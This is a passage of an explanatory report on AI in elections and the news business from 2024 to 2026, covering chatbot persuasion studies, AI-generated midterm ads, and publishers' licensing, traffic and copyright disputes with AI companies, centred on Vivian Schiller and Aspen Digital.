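Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science* the same month, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a percentage point on average, as Simon and Altay would have predicted. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to include more information both had much larger effects. The most persuasive versions tended to make more false claims. Conversations persuaded people considerably more than a written message from the same model.

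These results weaken one of Simon and Altay's premises, because an AI that answers a voter's objections is more persuasive than an advertisement. But reaching voters is still a problem. The researchers paid people to take part, and a campaign would need another way to get a voter who dislikes its candidate to spend ten minutes with its chatbot. Simon and Altay had already made this point about earlier experiments.

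### The 2026 midterms

In 2026, American campaigns paid to put AI-generated content in front of voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that by mid-October 2026 the project had counted 220 such advertisements and $137 million in spending. Republican advertisers had paid for 81% of the advertisements and Democrats for 12%, and only 27% carried a label disclosing AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put total spending at $187 million after the vote.

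Even these figures are too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers find AI use by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and checking suspicious images themselves. All three methods can miss ads with minor or well-hidden AI editing. The count also includes any use of AI, so most of the money may not have paid for deepfakes.

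Schiller and Latkowski correctly predicted that campaigns would experiment more with AI. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. In *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, Tuquero (2026) found that a conservative non-profit ran AI advertisements that skewed his words and positions. Talarico still won, and in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) concluded that such advertisements did not sway voters in the midterms as a whole, but would probably continue.

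The advertisements may still have had an effect in Texas. Republicans lost up and down the ballot that year, so Talarico might have won by more without them. He also turned them to his own use. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) described one of his advertisements, in which he walked through a warehouse of televisions showing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI". That message had an audience, since 95% of likely voters in a survey Greenwood cited called it unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something he had never said. Still, the fakes had money behind them and large audiences in 2026, which made it a harder test than 2024, and no visible swing followed.

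The midterms also bear on the argument over prevention. Schiller had called for cooperation in 2024, but *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the federal government's work with the states and industry was weakening before the midterms. If cooperation had held back a large threat in 2024, more should have got through in 2026. Yet CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached the same conclusion about foreign interference as about the advertisements. That favours the sceptics a little, but the comparison is far from clean, since voters had two more years' experience of AI and some company safeguards were still in place.

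Few people asked chatbots about the election. In a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 8% of American adults said they had. Most political questions in the chatbot records that researchers examined were requests for facts, such as the election date, and far fewer were about whom to vote for, so the kind of persuasion Lin and Hackenburg measured had a small audience. In a separate audit, accuracy on most questions about when, where and how to vote was about 92% to 95%, and it was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Even one wrong answer in twenty is serious when people are asking where to vote, and chatbots can make such errors without anyone trying to spread propaganda.

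The effect on trust is harder to judge, because an election result cannot measure it and trust was falling long before ChatGPT. The experts who spoke to CNA thought the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' fears that voters would start to doubt what was real. Schiller had expressed the same fear at Columbia in 2024.

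One operation from the autumn of 2026 was similar to what Schiller had worried about with weak local news. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI caught Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 news stories for them. The operatives offered the stories to small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

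## AI and the news business, 2023–26

Schiller has been more hopeful about AI in journalism than about AI in elections. In June 2025 she wrote the foreword to Felix Simon's *No Turning Back*, a report on how European publishers were using the technology. She recalled that ChatGPT had filled many people in the business with dread, because social media had already taken much of their revenue and their direct contact with readers, and now another set of technologies seemed "out to kill us". She called that sentiment "misguided". She wrote that generative AI presented "tremendous risk" to publishers but, like the arrival of the web, also gave them a chance to serve the public better.

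She had made the argument at greater length in *AI is a big opportunity for the news media. Let’s not blow it*, a 2024 essay for the *Columbia Journalism Review* written with Trei Brundrett, a Vox Media co-founder who was advising Aspen Digital. They compared generative AI to the internet rather than to social media, because it changed how people find and create information and let them shape the answers they got. Publishers had ignored bloggers at first, and many took a decade or more to treat the web as a medium of its own, but they thought publishers had much less time to adapt to AI. Technology companies were already combining publishers' reporting into new "articles", and an industry that waited might lose control of how people find news. Schiller and Brundrett argued that newsrooms could become "educated advocates" if they experimented early.

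Schiller and Brundrett wanted competing newsrooms to share what they learned, because no single newsroom could run all the necessary experiments. They listed seven subjects to work on: newsroom jobs, payment for training data, business models, bias, new products, editorial rules and public policy. They were firm about the attitude publishers should take, but each entry consisted mostly of questions they did not answer, such as whether publishers should block AI companies from copying their sites.

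In 2023 Aspen Digital's emerging-technology staff, including B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman, produced short primers to help journalists who cover AI understand what it is, how generative AI works and how to find experts. Reporters can easily choose the wrong expert. If a company says its tutoring chatbot will raise test scores, an engineer who builds language models can explain how the chatbot produces an answer but may know nothing about how children learn, so the reporter also needs an education researcher.

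### From experiments to routine use

Aspen Digital held its first large meeting on AI and news in early May 2024, with nearly 100 news executives, editors, technology company representatives and others. The media writer Mathew Ingram told CJR readers that month that Aspen Digital had hired him to report on the discussions. His *Here Come the Robots* was published in July, with an introduction by Schiller.

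Publishers were split over whether to sue AI companies or license their work to them. The New York Times and eight of Alden Global Capital's newspapers had sued. News Corp, the Associated Press and the Financial Times had signed licences, and publishers that did so said they wanted some influence over how AI products credit their work. Ingram thought that publishers that held out could miss their chance of payment, and that those that signed quickly might sell too cheaply because nobody had yet established a price.

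He also collected experiments. Richland Source, a local news outlet in Ohio, used automation to cover about 10,000 high school games a year. Finland's public broadcaster built a translation tool to publish in Ukrainian for refugees. Mark Hansen of Columbia University suggested that newsrooms use AI to study their own coverage, since some city neighbourhoods appear in the news only when there is a crime.

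Gina Chua, the executive editor of Semafor, asked the participants what they were trying to save. "We're not here to save journalists," she said, because she cared about the public's supply of civic information. Her distinction complicates Schiller's comparison with the web, because AI could make information easier to get while putting the people who gather it out of work.

By March 2025, when about 80 British and European media leaders met in London, newsrooms had moved from trying AI to using it every day. Simon found that they mostly used it for routine jobs such as transcription, translation and headlines. At Reuters, a tool called Fact Genie picked out the newsworthy facts in a press release, which halved the time it took to alert clients. Schiller wrote in her foreword that Aspen was struck by how quickly and carefully leading publishers were taking up AI. Simon, however, thought many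 of the examples "somewhat obvious" and saw publishers improving their existing services rather than changing them.

Executives were more enthusiastic than their staff, some of whom feared for their jobs. One unnamed manager said their newsroom did not see AI as a way of "reducing heads", but Simon heard more than one admission that restructuring would probably lead to job losses. The manager's reassurance has not held for the industry as a whole. In August 2026, Aspen Digital reported that the American broadcaster E.W. Scripps had eliminated more than 500 jobs and open roles, about 12% of its workforce, as it turned to automation. Scripps's shares rose more than 20%. The company said it wanted more reporters and more local coverage, and falling television advertising also gave it reason to cut costs.

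Many of the London executives planned to concentrate on work that AI cannot easily copy, such as investigations and expert analysis. Simon found no conclusive evidence that most readers would prefer such work or pay for it. He also noticed that people often mentioned trust without asking how readers experience AI-made news, and that small outlets, freelancers and publishers in poorer countries received little attention. Aspen Digital partly addressed the last omission with a meeting in Buenos Aires that October.

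### Losing the reader

The publishers' largest fear at both meetings was disintermediation, or losing direct contact with their audience because a platform or AI system delivers the information instead. For example, a resident who wanted to know whether the school board had voted to close her son's school used to search Google, click on the local paper's story and perhaps see an advertisement or an offer to subscribe. Now a chatbot, or the AI summary above Google's results, gives her the answer. The paper paid a reporter to cover the meeting, but she doesn't visit its site and it never learns that she was interested.

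In January 2026 Schiller launched *Signal & Trust*, Aspen Digital's monthly newsletter on AI and news. The first issue cited TollBit data showing that chatbots refer readers to websites at a rate 96% below traditional search. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but few publishers dispute that chatbots send them less traffic than search does.

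A publisher can lose visits without losing income. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, told Aspen Digital in the summer of 2026 that, to his surprise, the number of subscribers arriving through search had not yet fallen. Google still sent the magazine people who searched for "Atlantic coverage of Iran". It was losing those who asked what had happened in Iran that day, few of whom had ever subscribed. Losing such visitors does much less harm to a magazine with a loyal following than to a local site that depends on advertising.

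The dispute over training concerns an earlier stage, when a company copies huge amounts of text to build a language model. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. AI companies rely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially when it produces something new. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that defence for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. But the judge in the Anthropic case refused to excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and the judge in the Meta case said that training would often be illegal where authors could show that it damaged the market for their work. News publishers have a good chance of showing such damage, since a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to their site.

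Even if publishers won the copyright dispute over AI training, part of the problem would remain. Francesca Barber of Politico pointed out at Aspen's 2026 meeting that copyright protects how a journalist expresses a fact but not the fact itself. A chatbot that reports a school board's vote in its own words may therefore take most of the story's value without copying a sentence.

Publishers also have limited power to withhold their work. According to CJR, testimony in the Google antitrust case showed that Google could use articles in its AI summaries even after a publisher had opted out of training. Publishers could reliably prevent this only by removing their work from Google's search results. British regulators have since secured a separate opt-out, though Aspen Digital noted in the summer of 2026 that publishers had yet to use it.

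### The meeting in Los Altos

Schiller opened the July 2026 meeting in Los Altos, in Silicon Valley, by calling the state of news and AI unsustainable. Her 2024 essay with Brundrett was mainly about what newsrooms should do with AI, but she now asked more than 30 executives what publishers and AI companies needed from each other. Many were already negotiating in pairs, but she wanted a joint effort.

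Publishers most wanted data showing which questions their reporting helps to answer and whether anyone reads further. An Associated Press executive said they were "operating in the dark", because only the AI companies can see what people ask. Tom Rubin of OpenAI, speaking for himself, wanted publishers to say what they would like to build instead of listing what they had lost. Barber suggested letting people log in to their existing news subscriptions inside a chatbot. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen of The New York Times went further and wanted readers to be able to move between the chatbot's general answer and fuller coverage from the publishers they pay.

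Schiller conceded that an accurate answer drawn from many sources appeals to readers, even when it hurts the publishers of those sources. Figures presented that day from the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries showed that the share of people using chatbots for news each week had risen from 7% to 10% in a year and was almost 20% among those aged 18 to 24. Sarah Adler Hartman of The Texas Tribune added that people who distrust news on social media still rely on it, so publishers cannot count on distrust to bring readers back.

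According to Aspen Digital, some of the technology companies offered to work with publishers on user research, help them define new products, explore what data they could share, and continue their projects with local news. None of these offers involved paying for journalism or committed the companies to sharing data. A participant from the technology side said part of the reason was that, when companies decide how to use their engineers, the quality of information "is not emerging as important enough".

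### Whether to fight

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, had argued for confrontation a month earlier, at a congress of news executives in Marseille. The Reuters Institute republished his speech, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*. He said that AI companies pay for the engineers, chips and electricity their products need, but take the other people's work they also need without permission. He estimated that less than 0.5% of private American investment in AI goes to those who created that work. He told publishers to defend their rights, be careful about deals, lobby for new laws and join forces with other creative industries.

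Sulzberger also said that the largest newspapers had lost an average of more than 45% of their web traffic in four years. AI cannot account for all of that. Referrals from Twitter to news publishers, for instance, have fallen 70% since Elon Musk bought it in 2022, according to Aspen Digital.

Sulzberger and Schiller agree about using the technology. Sulzberger called for "aggressive and creative" use of AI in newsrooms, and his paper has signed a licensing deal. They differ over what publishers got wrong with the web. Schiller and Brundrett thought the industry had adopted it too slowly, while Sulzberger thought the industry had been naive to accept Silicon Valley's idea that information wants to be free. Schiller's own career lends his version some support, because it suggests that being early did not help much when the terms were bad. In 2007, when she ran NYTimes.com, the paper stopped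 charging for its columnists online because it expected more growth from advertising. It began charging readers again in 2011.

On the other hand, few publishers can sue as Sulzberger's paper has. By the time he spoke, its lawsuits had lasted two and a half years and cost more than $20 million. A victory might bring damages and better licences, but local editors still would not know what their readers ask chatbots, or get those readers back to their sites. They need the AI companies' cooperation for that, which Schiller was trying to arrange.

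The thin offers from Los Altos suggest that cooperation will achieve little without pressure. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking AI companies' crawlers, says that blocking has helped publishers to get deals. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, since AI companies have little reason to pay for content they can take for free. Publishers can also cooperate and apply pressure at the same time. The New York Times sent Grossman-Cohen to Los Altos while it was suing OpenAI, and Rubin was in the same room. Smaller publishers have less leverage alone, so collective efforts such as SPUR, a British-led coalition that the Associated Press joined in July 2026, may suit them better than a lawsuit or a private deal.

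Other critics object to AI in the newsroom itself. CJR's *Should the Press ‘Run Toward’ AI?* (2026) set the journalism professor Tom Rosenstiel against Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute. Rosenstiel, whose position is close to Schiller's, argued that if serious journalists keep away from AI, people without their standards will use it to supply the news. Radsch, who had taken part in Aspen's discussions in 2024, would accept AI for administration but not for making journalism. She said that states such as Russia now try to plant material in chatbots' answers, and that language models have biases whose effects are hard to trace. She also asked what sets reporters' work apart if they use the same models as everyone else.

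Her objection is strong against AI that writes stories but weaker against AI that searches records. Politico used AI to extract information from more than 13,000 court rulings for an investigation into mandatory detention, Barber told Aspen Digital. Reporters can check such findings against the rulings, and few newsrooms could spare the people to read them all. The choice of question and the checking set that work apart. Radsch's warning applies more strongly when an editor under pressure to save money skips the checking.

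### Funders and policy

The Siegel Family Endowment, hedge fund manager David Siegel's foundation, was the main funder of the meetings in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the first two, and the Knight and Ford foundations and Omidyar Network also contributed in 2024. No AI company is among the funders named in these reports, which matters in a discussion of whether those companies should pay for news.

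Foundation money has critics too. Tim Schwab argued in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2020 that the Gates Foundation's grants to news organisations, which he put at more than $250 million, discouraged hard reporting on the foundation. Aspen Digital's newsletter is a small example of why such ties need disclosure. The fifth issue introduced Siegel as "one of the leading philanthropic voices" and carried an interview with Siegel's president, Katy Knight, without mentioning there that Siegel paid for Aspen's work on news. The first issue featured the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, again without mentioning that Schiller sat on the board of the trust that owns the group. Neither interview looks like a favour to AI companies, and Knight complained that they profit from journalism "without returning value to its source".

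In December 2025 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced $75.8 million in grants. The largest grant listed in its announcement, *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, was $1.25 million for the Aspen Institute "to enhance public understanding and policy discourse around AI". Schiller, speaking as a grantee, praised the foundation's commitment in the same announcement as "an investment in public trust". Within a year she was the foundation's chief executive, though nothing suggests that the grant and the job were connected.

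She has been much less specific about regulation than about adoption. In the 2024 essay, she and Brundrett asked what rules publishers should support for generative AI, but proposed none. Aspen Digital's *AI & News* describes the programme's role as helping others develop their own approaches "rather than prescribing solutions". Sulzberger wants laws that require AI companies to identify their bots and disclose how they use journalism, and that make the companies liable for defamatory answers. If Schiller had endorsed those laws, she might have found it harder to get OpenAI and Google to Los Altos. In the essay and her two introductions, she discusses lost income for publishers and false or biased information for the public, but not larger fears about AI, such as people losing control of it.

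At the foundation, Schiller can fund projects as well as bring people together. Its 2025 grants included $400,000 for the Tiny News Collective to provide AI-driven tools and coaching to small local newsrooms, and $300,000 for Hacks/Hackers to help small and medium-sized newsrooms adopt AI. These newsrooms, which Simon found on the margins of the London discussion, can't afford lawyers like Sulzberger's or engineers like Politico's.
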